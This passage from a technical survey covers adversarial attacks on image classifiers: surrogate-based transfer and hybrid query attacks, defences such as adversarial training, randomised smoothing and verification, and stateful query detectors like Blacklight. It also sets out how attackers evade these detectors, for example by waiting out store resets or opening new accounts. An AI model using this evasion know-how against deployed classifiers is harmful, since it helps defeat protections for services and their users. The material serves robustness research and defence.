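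*Defense That Attacks*, from December 2025, found that adversarially trained models make good surrogates. Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore patterns that small changes can reverse, so these models should make poor surrogates if those patterns fully explained transfer. The study adversarially trained 36 architectures with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. Its transfer test used four small surrogates and eight large targets, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version, and attacked 2,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16/255.

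The table shows the targets' average accuracy. The first row is an average of the accuracies published for each target on unaltered images.

| Surrogate | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

The choice of surrogate mattered most against adversarially trained targets. Standard surrogates lowered those targets' accuracy by 16 points, while adversarially trained surrogates lowered it by 51. Against standard targets, adversarially trained surrogates had an advantage of about 6 points, but the standard surrogate did better in 5 of the 32 pairings. Three of those five paired a small model with a larger one from the same family, such as DenseNet-121 with DenseNet-201. A standard model from the target's family can therefore be a better surrogate than an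 adversarially trained one, but an attacker who knows nothing about the target cannot deliberately choose such a model.

*Defense That Attacks* attributes the result to object-level features. In maps of which pixels mattered to DenseNet-121, the adversarially trained version relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the standard version relied more on feather texture and background. A few maps are weak evidence for a general mechanism. A smoother loss could produce the same result, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

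The attacker could also change each pixel value by up to 16/255, eight times the limit used in training. A pattern that survives a change of 2/255 may be easy to reverse at 16/255, so the result does not rule out the fragile-pattern explanation. White-box PGD had already reduced every adversarially trained model to between about 3% and 13% accuracy at 5/255. The experiment therefore shows how robust models fail well beyond their training budget, but not whether adversarial examples made on one robust model fool another within that budget.

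The result is still a problem for tests that use a single standard surrogate, usually ResNet-50. A defence may do well in such a test only because the surrogate was unsuitable. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that a well-chosen surrogate can produce high success rates by itself, so a permissive test can instead overestimate how well an attack transfers.

### Letting queries correct the surrogate

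Hybrid attacks use a surrogate to choose changes to the input and the target's replies to correct them. If the target returns scores, the attacker computes the surrogate's gradient and uses two queries to measure the slope of the target's loss along it, as in gradient estimation. If the loss rises along the gradient, the attacker steps in that direction. If it falls, the attacker steps the other way. If it hardly changes, the surrogate's gradient is not useful at that point, and the attacker tries random directions instead.

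If the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the target's, two queries along it would reveal as much about the direction of the target's gradient as about 3,000 queries along random directions. Most attacks still mix in some random directions, because the surrogate's gradient always misses part of the target's.

An attacker can also use the surrogate just for a first attempt. Suya and colleagues did this in the test described earlier, and Square Attack then needed far fewer queries. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* likewise reports that transferred examples reduced the queries needed for targeted attacks.

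Even one-bit replies can help if the attacker has many surrogates. In the deepfake experiment, an example built on another detector fooled the target 7.2% of the time on average with AutoAttack, and 19.5% with the other attack. When Mamede and colleagues counted an image as a success if any surrogate and either attack produced a version that fooled the target, the average success rate rose to 64.5%. They excluded surrogates that had the target's architecture or were trained on its complete set of manipulated images.

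They present this figure as an upper bound for the surrogates they had, and it is not the success rate of a single attempt. For a target trained on one type of manipulation, the rules left 30 surrogates and two attacks, so an attacker might have to send 60 versions of an image to find one that works. Sixty queries is few for a label-only attack, but an attacker limited to one attempt would have a success rate closer to the averages.

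### Why targeted transfer is harder

In an untargeted attack, the attacker only needs the surrogate to identify changes that move an input out of its correct class. In a targeted attack, the surrogate must also predict which class the attacked model will assign instead. Two models may agree on which changes make a dog look less like a dog, yet disagree on whether the result is a cat or a cushion.

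Targeted attacks also take more work on the surrogate. Wang and colleagues allow 300 iterations for them, compared with 10 for untargeted attacks.

Mao and colleagues measured both kinds of transfer on the four commercial services, averaging over many surrogates and attack methods. The untargeted rate is the share of altered images that a service no longer labeled correctly. The targeted rate is the share to which it gave the same wrong label as the surrogate.

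| Service | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| B | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| C | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| D | 6.4% | 9.7% |
| Average | 14.0% | 6.6% |

Service D reverses the order because the services return several labels at once, so an image can gain the wrong label without losing the right one. The rates also include mistakes that a service would make on unaltered images. An earlier study concluded that targeted attacks almost never transfer, but these results suggest that they transfer more often than that. The results are more than four years old, and the services have probably replaced their models since.

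The two targeted methods in this test did worse than most of the others, even at producing targeted errors. This is weak evidence about targeted attacks in general, because both methods look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, and a change that only just fools the surrogate may not fool a different model.

A targeted attacker may face a further obstacle if the surrogate has no class for the label they want. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* reports that targeted attacks can transfer even between models with no labels in common. It also finds that attacks on a surrogate's intermediate features appear stronger than attacks on its final output.

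## The three defences that surveys treat as central

A transfer attack can send its target just one query, so a defence has to work on that single input. Vassilev and colleagues name three classes of defence that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Adversarial training teaches a model to classify attacked inputs correctly. The other two offer certified robustness, a proof that no change to the input within a given size can alter a particular prediction.

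The list is short because stronger attacks have defeated most other proposals. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) catalogues many more defences and warns that no single one covers every threat. It still includes defensive distillation, with the original claim that it cut one attack's success rate from 95% to under 0.5%, which the survey attributes to gradients shrinking by a factor of 10³⁰. The survey's entry does not mention that attackers defeated distillation by using surrogate models.

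### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training data small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss small after an attacker has done their worst:

minimise over θ the average, over all training pairs (x, y), of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem from the first section, and the minimum outside is the defender's. No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so in practice training uses a short attack to approximate the solution. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general form of the training loop below.

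1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Hold θ fixed and attack each image, usually with a few steps of PGD.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.
4. Adjust θ to lower that loss, then go on to the next batch.

Step 2 has to run again for every batch because each update to θ changes which alterations fool the model, and this adds a lot of computation. One PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary training update. With the seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used, each update therefore takes about eight times as much computation as usual. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a range of 3 to 30 times.

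A single-step attack reduces the factor to about two, but the model may learn to resist only that one step. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a single-step method on CIFAR-100, a 100-class dataset similar to CIFAR-10, came within about a point of ten-step training at a budget of 8/255. At 32/255 its robust accuracy was zero, while ten-step training kept about 4%.

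Wang and colleagues found a safer way to reduce computation, using weak attacks early in training and stronger ones at the end. They first train on images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels with a one-step attack, then fine-tune briefly at full size with three steps. On a mid-sized vision transformer, shrinking the images cut computation to a quarter and lowered clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) by 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 2 points. Without the fine-tuning, robust accuracy was 13 points lower. The reduced computation let them train a model with a billion parameters on more than a billion images from the web, whereas the largest earlier models had about 200 million parameters.

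### How robust the best models are

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard combination of attacks mentioned earlier. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 of RobustBench's adversarially trained models in July 2026, when the newest dated from 2024. The table gives the top entry for each benchmark, as well as a vision transformer from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025).

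| Benchmark and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | RobustBench's best | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 0.5 | RobustBench's best | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | RobustBench's best | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ of 4/255 | RobustBench's best | 78.8% | 62.1% |

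For CIFAR-10, this is a large improvement on the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured in 2017 at the same budget with a weaker attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) separately supports the ImageNet figure. It reports a robust accuracy of 62.3% for a similar model on 1,000 images, accurate to about 3 points.

The highest ImageNet figure, 71.0%, comes from outside this ranking. Wang and colleagues reported it in January 2024 for their billion-parameter model, also under AutoAttack and at the same budget of 4/255. They used about a thousand times as many training images as ImageNet contains, whereas 29 of the 30 ImageNet models that Bunzel analysed used no additional data. Their result is therefore better evidence for the effect of scale than for the effect of any particular training method.

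These figures apply only at the stated budget. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, a small CIFAR-10 network with ten-step training had 47% robust accuracy at 8/255, 33% at 12/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

Even at 8/255, a perfect score may be the wrong target. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) measured how robustness on CIFAR-10 grows with model size, data and computation, and reached 73.7% accuracy under attack. Its fitted curves level off below 100%. People also failed to classify many of the altered images that the best model got wrong. In a 32-by-32-pixel image, a change of 8/255 aimed at a robust model can evidently make the subject hard to recognise. Some of the model's remaining errors are therefore due to a flaw in the test,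 though it is hard to tell how many.

Progress now also takes a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues raised a large vision transformer's score from 72.2% to 75.0% by training it five times as long. If each of their 10,000 passes covered 50,000 images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the longer run would have taken about 43 hours on a large block of Google's specialised chips.

### Randomised smoothing

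Adversarial training comes without a guarantee, since a stronger attack might still succeed where AutoAttack fails. Randomised smoothing gives one. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Lecuyer and co-authors proposed it and Cohen and co-authors improved it. It wraps an existing classifier, the base classifier, in a vote:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ for every pixel value.
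2. Classify all the copies with the base classifier.
3. Return the label that comes up most often.
4. Estimate p, the probability that a noisy copy gets this label. If p is above one half, certify the prediction within an ℓ2 radius R.

The radius is:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. No perturbation with an ℓ2 length below 1.16 can change the vote's result.

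This follows from the worst case for the defender, in which the base classifier's decision boundary is flat rather than curved and the attacker moves the image straight towards it. Only the noise in that direction matters, and it follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the image. Moving the image that far leaves half of the copies on each side, and any shorter move leaves a majority on the correct side.

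The proof doesn't depend on the internals of the base classifier, which is why smoothing works even on ImageNet. But the certified ℓ2 radius of 1.16 is small by the standards of ℓ∞ attacks. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 12.2, more than ten times that radius. A change of length 1.16, spread evenly over all 150,528 values, moves each by about three-quarters of one brightness level. The certificate does cover a change from 0 to 1 in a single colour value.

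Adding more noise soon fails as a remedy. To certify 12.2 at the same p, the defender would need a σ above 5 on pixel values that run from 0 to 1, and no classifier could recognise anything in the result. Even at σ = 0.5, an ordinary classifier does badly on the noisy images. Vassilev and colleagues describe a recent variant that first cleans each copy with a diffusion model, a generator trained to remove noise, and then passes it to a standard high-accuracy classifier.

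Estimating p adds a further difficulty, because the defender sees only a sample of votes and has to allow for sampling error. If all of 1,000 copies get the same label, the defender can claim with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. A unanimous vote of 100,000 copies raises the radius only to about 1.9. Each certificate takes hundreds or thousands of runs of the base classifier and still has a small chance of being wrong. Some inputs get no useful certificate, and Vassilev and colleagues write that the method typically certifies only "a subset of testing samples".

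### Formal verification

Formal verification tries to prove robustness from the network's parameters, without sampling. The simplest technique, bound propagation, passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values.

This example uses a network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, and two hidden units that replace negative values with zero, as units in many image networks do. A positive output means class A and a negative one means class B. Without an attack, the hidden units are 0.8 and 0.4 and the output is 0.3, so the label is A. The table shows what happens when an attacker can change each input by up to 0.05 or 0.1.

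| Quantity | Range at a budget of 0.05 | Range at a budget of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Output = h₁ − h₂ − 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.7 |

With a budget of 0.05, the lowest possible output is positive, so the table proves that no attack within that budget works. With a budget of 0.1, the range includes negative values, so the calculation doesn't show whether an attack would work.

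In fact the prediction is safe at 0.1 as well. Both hidden units stay positive here, so h₁ − h₂ equals 2x₂ and the output never falls below 0.1. The calculation missed this because it combined the smallest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.5, with the largest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.7, and x₁ can't be both. Bounds computed without accounting for how the units depend on one another are too loose, and they get looser with every layer. Systems such as DeepPoly tighten them by tracking linear relations between units.

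Exact methods consider each undecided unit both off (with a value of zero) and on, because the network is linear once every unit's state is fixed. Two undecided units give at most four combinations, and 50 give up to about 10¹⁵. Good solvers rule out most combinations early, but the worst-case running time is still exponential in the number of undecided units.

Reluplex, the first well-known exact verifier, handled networks of about 300 hidden units that gave collision-avoidance advice to aircraft. Newer verifiers, such as α,β-CROWN, can handle convolutional networks with millions of parameters, at least for small budgets. The Swin-L model that Reznik and colleagues tested has 197 million parameters. Vassilev and colleagues also note that verifiers support only some arithmetic operations, so a change to a network's design can prevent verification even when the network is small enough.

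### Why robustness costs accuracy

All three defences lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. An artificial example by Tsipras and co-authors shows how that can happen even to a defender with unlimited data. Suppose there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals the correct label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise.
- Each of 10,000 weak features is the label times 0.03, plus random noise with a variance of 1.

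A single weak feature points to the right class only 51% of the time. But averaging 10,000 of them shrinks the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.01, which puts the expected average three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses the average is right 99.87% of the time, far more often than one that uses the strong feature.

An attacker who can shift each feature by up to 0.06 can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side, which drops accuracy to 0.13%. The strong feature, which is either +1 or −1, barely changes, so a classifier that uses it alone scores 95% with or without the attack.

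Combining the strong feature with the weak ones does not remove the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. After the attack, an input of class +1 has the weak features of class −1 and, usually, a strong feature that still points to +1. A clean input of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong looks the same, so any classifier that labels one correctly gets the other wrong. These confusing clean inputs make up 5% of the clean data, and the attacked inputs that resemble them make up 95% of the attacked data, a ratio of 19 to 1. Each percentage point of clean accuracy above 95% therefore means losing at least 19 points of robust accuracy. At 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy can be at most 19%.

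Bunzel credits this analysis with showing that the trade-off is inherent. It is inherent to data with one reliable feature and thousands of faint ones, but whether photographs fit that description is an empirical question.

Papers on robust models seldom report how accurate the same architecture is with ordinary training, so the size of the trade-off in practice has been hard to determine. Bunzel filled in the missing figures. Where an exact match was available, robust models were on average 7.9 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 at the same budget, and 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255. For CIFAR-10 with the milder ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the difference was 4.0 points.

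These averages may understate the loss in accuracy. The ImageNet baselines come from the original training recipes, though better ones exist, and many CIFAR-10 baselines come from older public projects and papers. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ track also had additional training data. A fair test would train both versions of each network with the same recipe on the same data.

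### How far more data narrows the gap

More data would not help in the two-feature example, because even a classifier built from the exact distributions would have the same trade-off. So if more data does narrow the gap for real images, some of that gap must come from a shortage of examples.

Wu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence. They adversarially trained a vision transformer on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and images from a pool of 50 million generated by a diffusion model. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and they measured robust accuracy with 40 steps of PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack.

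| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Both kinds of accuracy rise by about 17 points. If the two were simply in competition, one should have paid for the other.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. The training method, TRADES, has a setting β that controls how heavily the loss penalises a model for changing its prediction under attack. Raising β is supposed to increase robustness but lower clean accuracy. With the generated data, raising it from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 94.4% to 93.1% and also lowered robust accuracy, from 71.3% to 70.7%.

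However, the table does not isolate the effect of training for robustness. Vision transformers need a great deal of data even for ordinary training, so an undefended one would also have done poorly on the 50,000 real images alone. Without results for an undefended model, it is unclear how much of the 17-point rise in clean accuracy is related to defending against attacks.

The leaderboard data are broader but rougher. According to Bunzel, the average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for models published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. The best ordinary model improved from 87.5% to 91.0% over the same period, so the difference shrank from 25 points to under 14. Larger and better architectures account for some of this. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust models are still about 6 points below the best ordinary one.

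*Double Visual Defense* (2025) applies adversarial training throughout the web-scale pre-training of models that link images and text, whereas earlier work added it in a short final stage on ImageNet. It reports better robustness with little or no loss of accuracy on clean images. If independent tests confirm this, much of the accuracy loss measured on small benchmarks comes from the benchmarks' size. The large loss on CIFAR-100 is consistent with this explanation, since CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, though its classes are also harder to tell apart.

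### What they offer against a black-box attacker

None of the three defences relies on secrecy, so each protects against black-box attackers at least as well as against white-box ones. Adversarial training removes many of the adversarial examples that query and transfer attacks would have to find. RobustBench's best CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.3% under AutoAttack, a mostly white-box combination of attacks that includes Square Attack. AutoAttack therefore turns a correct classification into an error on about 18% of all images. A black-box attacker with the same perturbation budget is unlikely to do much better, however many queries the owner allows. This protection weakens quickly beyond the budget used in training, as the transfer attacks between adversarially trained models showed.

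A certificate rules out every attack within its radius, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. It is harder to use on a live service, which receives the altered image rather than the original and can certify only its prediction for the altered image. If the certified radius is 1.16 and the attacker moved the image by less than that, the original would have got the same label, so the attack has failed. But an attacker who moves the image by 5 may push it so far into the wrong class that the wrong label also has a large certified radius, because a certificate shows only that a label is stable, not that it is correct.

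The perturbation budget doesn't constrain attackers who don't start from a particular image. Reznik and colleagues adjusted the input to an image generator to search for pictures on which two robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed. Their search used only the models' scores, as a score-based attacker would, and tried 22 candidates in each of at most 500 rounds, or up to 11,000 evaluations per model. They then asked 60 people which of the two labels fitted each picture.

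Other participants' majority choice predicted a person's answer about 85% to 87% of the time. Each of the four models predicted the answer about half the time, no better than chance, on pictures built to make it disagree with another model. Because the pictures were selected this way, the result is not an error rate for ordinary use. On the same pictures, 17 other robust models not used in the search agreed with people 67% of the time, compared with 81% agreement between one person and another. Vassilev and colleagues note that adversarial training gives models "more semantic meaning than standard models". On this evidence, these models are still far from categorising pictures as people do, and a black-box attacker can find the pictures on which they differ.

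### Detecting adversarial examples instead

A defender might instead have the model detect and refuse suspicious inputs, without trying to label them correctly. Researchers have proposed many such detectors, but all ten that Carlini and Wagner examined failed. Vassilev and colleagues cite a later result by Tramèr that explains why detecting these inputs isn't much easier than labelling them correctly.

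Suppose that someone has a classifier with a working detector. It accepts clean inputs and labels them correctly, and for any altered input within a distance ε of a clean one, it gives either the correct label or a refusal. Tramèr's argument turns this into a classifier that never refuses and withstands changes of up to ε/2:

1. Receive an input z, which an attacker may have moved by up to ε/2 from a clean image x.
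2. Search everything within ε/2 of z for an input that the detector accepts.
3. Return the label of that input.

The search always finds a point, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts it. Any point the search finds is accepted by the detector and within ε/2 of z, so it is within ε of x and, by assumption, has the correct label. If the detector works on only some share of images, the new classifier works on the same share.

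Conversely, a defender with a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2 can build a detector that works up to ε by rejecting any input for which the classifier gives two different labels within a distance of ε/2. So the two problems are equally hard, apart from a factor of two in the perturbation budget and the computation needed for the search.

The main caveat to this result is the amount of computation required. Nobody can search every image within ε/2 of another, so the construction doesn't produce a usable classifier, and a fast detector could exist where no fast robust classifier does. The theorem also counts false alarms on clean inputs as errors and assumes that the attacker knows about the detector, which isn't the case in tests that only use attacks that ignore it.

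The result is most useful as a check on published claims. If a paper reported a CIFAR-10 detector that handles 90% of images correctly at a budget of 16/255, Tramèr's argument would imply that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 exists, at least in principle. The best classifier built so far reaches about 75% at 8/255. The paper's claim might be true, but a weak test would be the more likely explanation.

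The theorem applies to detectors that judge each input separately. A service that receives thousands of queries can also compare them, and an attacker searching for a decision boundary has to send many nearly identical ones.

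## Defences that restrict or monitor queries

Besides comparing incoming queries, an operator who controls access to a model can make each reply less informative, distort it, or limit how many replies a customer gets. These measures make adversarial examples harder to find but do not remove them, because the model itself is unchanged.

### Labels, rounding and noise

Returning only a label withholds the confidence scores that score-based attackers use to guide their search. Honest users also lose the scores, so they cannot tell a confident prediction from a doubtful one, which matters if they rank results or pass borderline cases to a person. Hiding the scores also protects less than it used to, because untargeted label-only attacks such as DPAttack now need few queries to fool ordinary image classifiers.

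Rounding keeps more of the scores' value, since few customers would miss the extra digits. If a service rounds to two decimals, 0.912 and 0.914 both come back as 0.91. An attacker therefore learns nothing from a probe that moves the score from one to the other, but still learns something from a probe that moves it to 0.88. Rounding should hinder attacks that rely on tiny probes more than attacks like Square Attack, which make large changes.

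The operator can also add random noise to the input or the scores. The results in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, from October 2026, suggest that noise is not an easy defence against score-based attacks, although *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* describes both adding noise and truncating the scores that way. The table shows how often Square Attack succeeded on CIFAR-10 within 1,000 queries, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. Distortion, which the October 2026 paper measured on ImageNet, is the sum of the absolute changes to the class probabilities and can be at most 2.

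| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy lost (points) | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | – | – |
| Noise on the input | 80.5% | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| Noise on the raw scores | 64.1% | 0.6 | 0.26 |
| Random scaling of the raw scores | 47.3% | 0 | 0.33 |
| AAA, which reverses local slopes | 43.4% | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| Gradient confusion | 30.7% | 0 | 0.58 |

Adding noise is a weak defence partly because attackers can average it out. The average of 100 noisy replies has a tenth of the noise of a single reply. Gradient confusion, the paper's own proposal, avoids this by returning scores that are consistently misleading. It computes the model's true gradient and adjusts the probabilities to point the attacker in a different direction, while keeping the top label the same.

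The defence does not reduce accuracy, but only because accuracy depends on the top label alone. A distortion of 0.58 means that, on average, 29 percentage points of probability moved from some classes to others, so customers who rely on the scores would get poor ones. The average distortion also exceeds the 0.5 limit that the method was set to enforce, perhaps because the method rescales the scores afterwards.

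The robustness figures may also be too favourable, because the adaptive attacks were a weak test. On a vision transformer, two attacks adapted to defences of this kind succeeded on 24% and 30% of images, while the ordinary Square Attack they build on succeeded on 34%.

*Dashed Line Defense* says that one advantage of changing the outputs after classification is that this preserves the predicted label, whereas changing the input may not. (Noise on the raw scores is an exception, since it sometimes changes which class comes first.) But preserving the label also leaves the model open to label-only attacks, because an attacker who ignores the scores sees the same labels as before. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, gradient confusion held one score-based attack to a 20% success rate. DPAttack, which uses only labels, succeeded on 97.5% of images with the same architecture, budget and query limit.

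### Rate limits

A rate limit restricts how many replies a customer can get, without changing the replies themselves. In that test, DPAttack needed about 160 queries per success, including the queries used in failed attempts. A limit of 1,000 queries a day would still allow one account to produce about six adversarial images a day. A limit low enough to prevent this would also block many honest customers, especially those who process images in bulk. An attacker can also open more accounts to get more queries.

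### Blacklight and the store of past queries

Stateful detection looks for the trail that a search leaves behind. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), by Chen, Carlini and Wagner, proposed storing past queries and measuring how close each new one is to its nearest neighbours. The comparison was slow, so the detector cleared its store after each detection. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, made the comparison fast enough to keep the store for a day or more. Their system works as follows:

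1. Round every pixel value to a coarse level, in steps of 50 on the 0–255 scale, so that most small changes disappear.
2. Lay the values out in a row and slide a window along it. With a window of 20 values, a CIFAR-10 image gives 3,053 overlapping windows.
3. Turn each window into a number with a one-way hash function and a secret value. The same window always gives the same number, but an outsider cannot predict it.
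4. Keep the 50 hashes that come first in numerical order as the image's fingerprint.
5. Reject the query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored one.

Changing one pixel value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 windows, so near-duplicates usually have almost the same fingerprint. Rejecting near-duplicates withholds the replies that would show the attacker which small changes help. According to Li and colleagues, a million fingerprints take up about 2 GB.

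Blacklight detected every attack in tests on four image datasets with five attack methods, including Boundary Attack and HopSkipJumpAttack. Detection took 2 to 7 queries on average, except for Boundary Attack, which took 19 to 48. When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Some of the attacks would have failed on most images anyway, but others normally needed only about a thousand queries. The false-positive rate on the test images was under 0.1%.

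Rejecting nearly all of an attack's queries matters more than detecting the attack. On CIFAR-10, the 2019 detector also detected every attack, after about 50 queries, but it flagged fewer than 2% of the attack queries. Attackers who continued from new accounts succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

Clearing the store creates another weakness, because an attacker can wait for each reset and then resume. Li and colleagues calculated that the fastest attack would need 1,092 resets, or about three years if the operator cleared the store daily. That estimate is now out of date, because half of DPAttack's successes on ImageNet took 36 queries or fewer, which would take about five weeks at one query per daily reset. The comparison is rough, because the earlier attack was targeted and DPAttack's was not. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) tries to catch long-running attacks by linking similar queries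 in a graph and moving harmless ones to disk, but it also resets its store periodically.

### Honest near-duplicates and adaptive attackers

Honest customers also send similar images, for example from a fixed security camera. In June 2026, *Enhancing Stateful Detection* tested Blacklight on four kinds of query sequences, using 100 sequences of each kind and 50 queries per sequence. The table shows how many sequences Blacklight flagged as attacks, first with its default settings and then with settings tuned for overall accuracy.

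| Sequences of 50 queries | CIFAR-10, default | CIFAR-10, tuned | ImageNet, default | ImageNet, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 100 | 53 | 100 | 41 |
| Unrelated images | 0 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| One image with random noise added | 97 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 100 | 0 | 96 | 0 |

Tuning Blacklight removed all the false alarms, but it then missed about half of the attacks. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive upper limits on detection rates for a general class of such detectors, so better settings alone may not remove the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks.

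The 2026 paper adds a second check, for drift in the model's scores. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier replies, so the scores drift in a way that scores for unrelated images should not. With this check, the paper's detector recognised all 100 attack sequences on each dataset and raised no false alarms. A scene that changes gradually might also produce drifting scores, so it would be useful to test the detector on other kinds of video.

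In a harder test, with 50 attack queries hidden among 7,000 honest ones, the paper reported an average false-positive rate of 6% on ImageNet. It defines this rate both as the share of honest queries that raise an alarm and as the share of alarms that are false. The first definition would give 420 false alarms, which is probably more than an operator could tolerate, and the second would give about three, which an operator could tolerate.

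The original results also came mostly from attacks that weren't designed to avoid detection, and the methods of hiding attacks that Li and colleagues did test failed or were impractical. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) presented stronger adaptive attacks. In the 2026 paper's tests, attacks of this kind succeeded against Blacklight on 35% and 55% of ImageNet images but on none from CIFAR-10. None succeeded against the new detector within 50,000 queries, but with only 20 images per dataset, a true success rate of up to about 14% could still produce no successes. The attacks also predate the new detector, so they weren't designed to get past its second check.

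As of 2026, stateful detection is good at stopping attacks not designed to evade it, but has had mixed results against attackers who adapt. Vassilev and colleagues do not include it among the three classes of defence they consider resilient.

### Why some queries cost more than others

Query counts treat every query alike. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is the wrong measure for systems that filter out malware or banned images. An upload that passes the filter costs the user almost nothing, while one that the classifier flags as bad can lead to a suspended account. With c₀ for the basic cost of any query and c₁ for the extra cost of a flagged one, the attacker's total is:

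cost = (all queries) · c₀ + (flagged queries) · c₁

Suppose an attack takes 10,000 queries, the classifier flags half of them, and the operator bans an account after 100 flags. The attack produces 5,000 flags and uses up 50 accounts. Halving the number of unflagged queries would not reduce the number of accounts used.

A share of one half is realistic, because label-only attacks search along the decision boundary and their queries repeatedly fall on both sides of it. Debenedetti and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier and counted a query as flagged if it received the original image's label, which the attacker was trying to change. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach an ℓ2 distance of 10 or an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255. The last column is calculated assuming a ban after ten flags.

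| Attack | Norm | All queries | Flagged | Accounts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ2 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) | 498 |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) | 385 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | ℓ2 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) | 96 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | ℓ∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) | 179 |
| RayS | ℓ∞ | 328 | 244 (74%) | 25 |

Within each norm, the attack with the fewest queries also has the fewest flags, so the usual measure still ranks these attacks correctly. The ranking changes once an attacker makes more unflagged queries to avoid flagged ones. Suppose the boundary could be at any of 1,000 points along a line. Bisection finds it in about 10 queries, of which about five are flagged. Starting at the unflagged end and moving one point at a time takes about 500 queries on average, but only the last is flagged. The slower search avoids about four flags but needs about 490 more queries, so it is better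 for the attacker if one flag is worse than about 120 ordinary queries.

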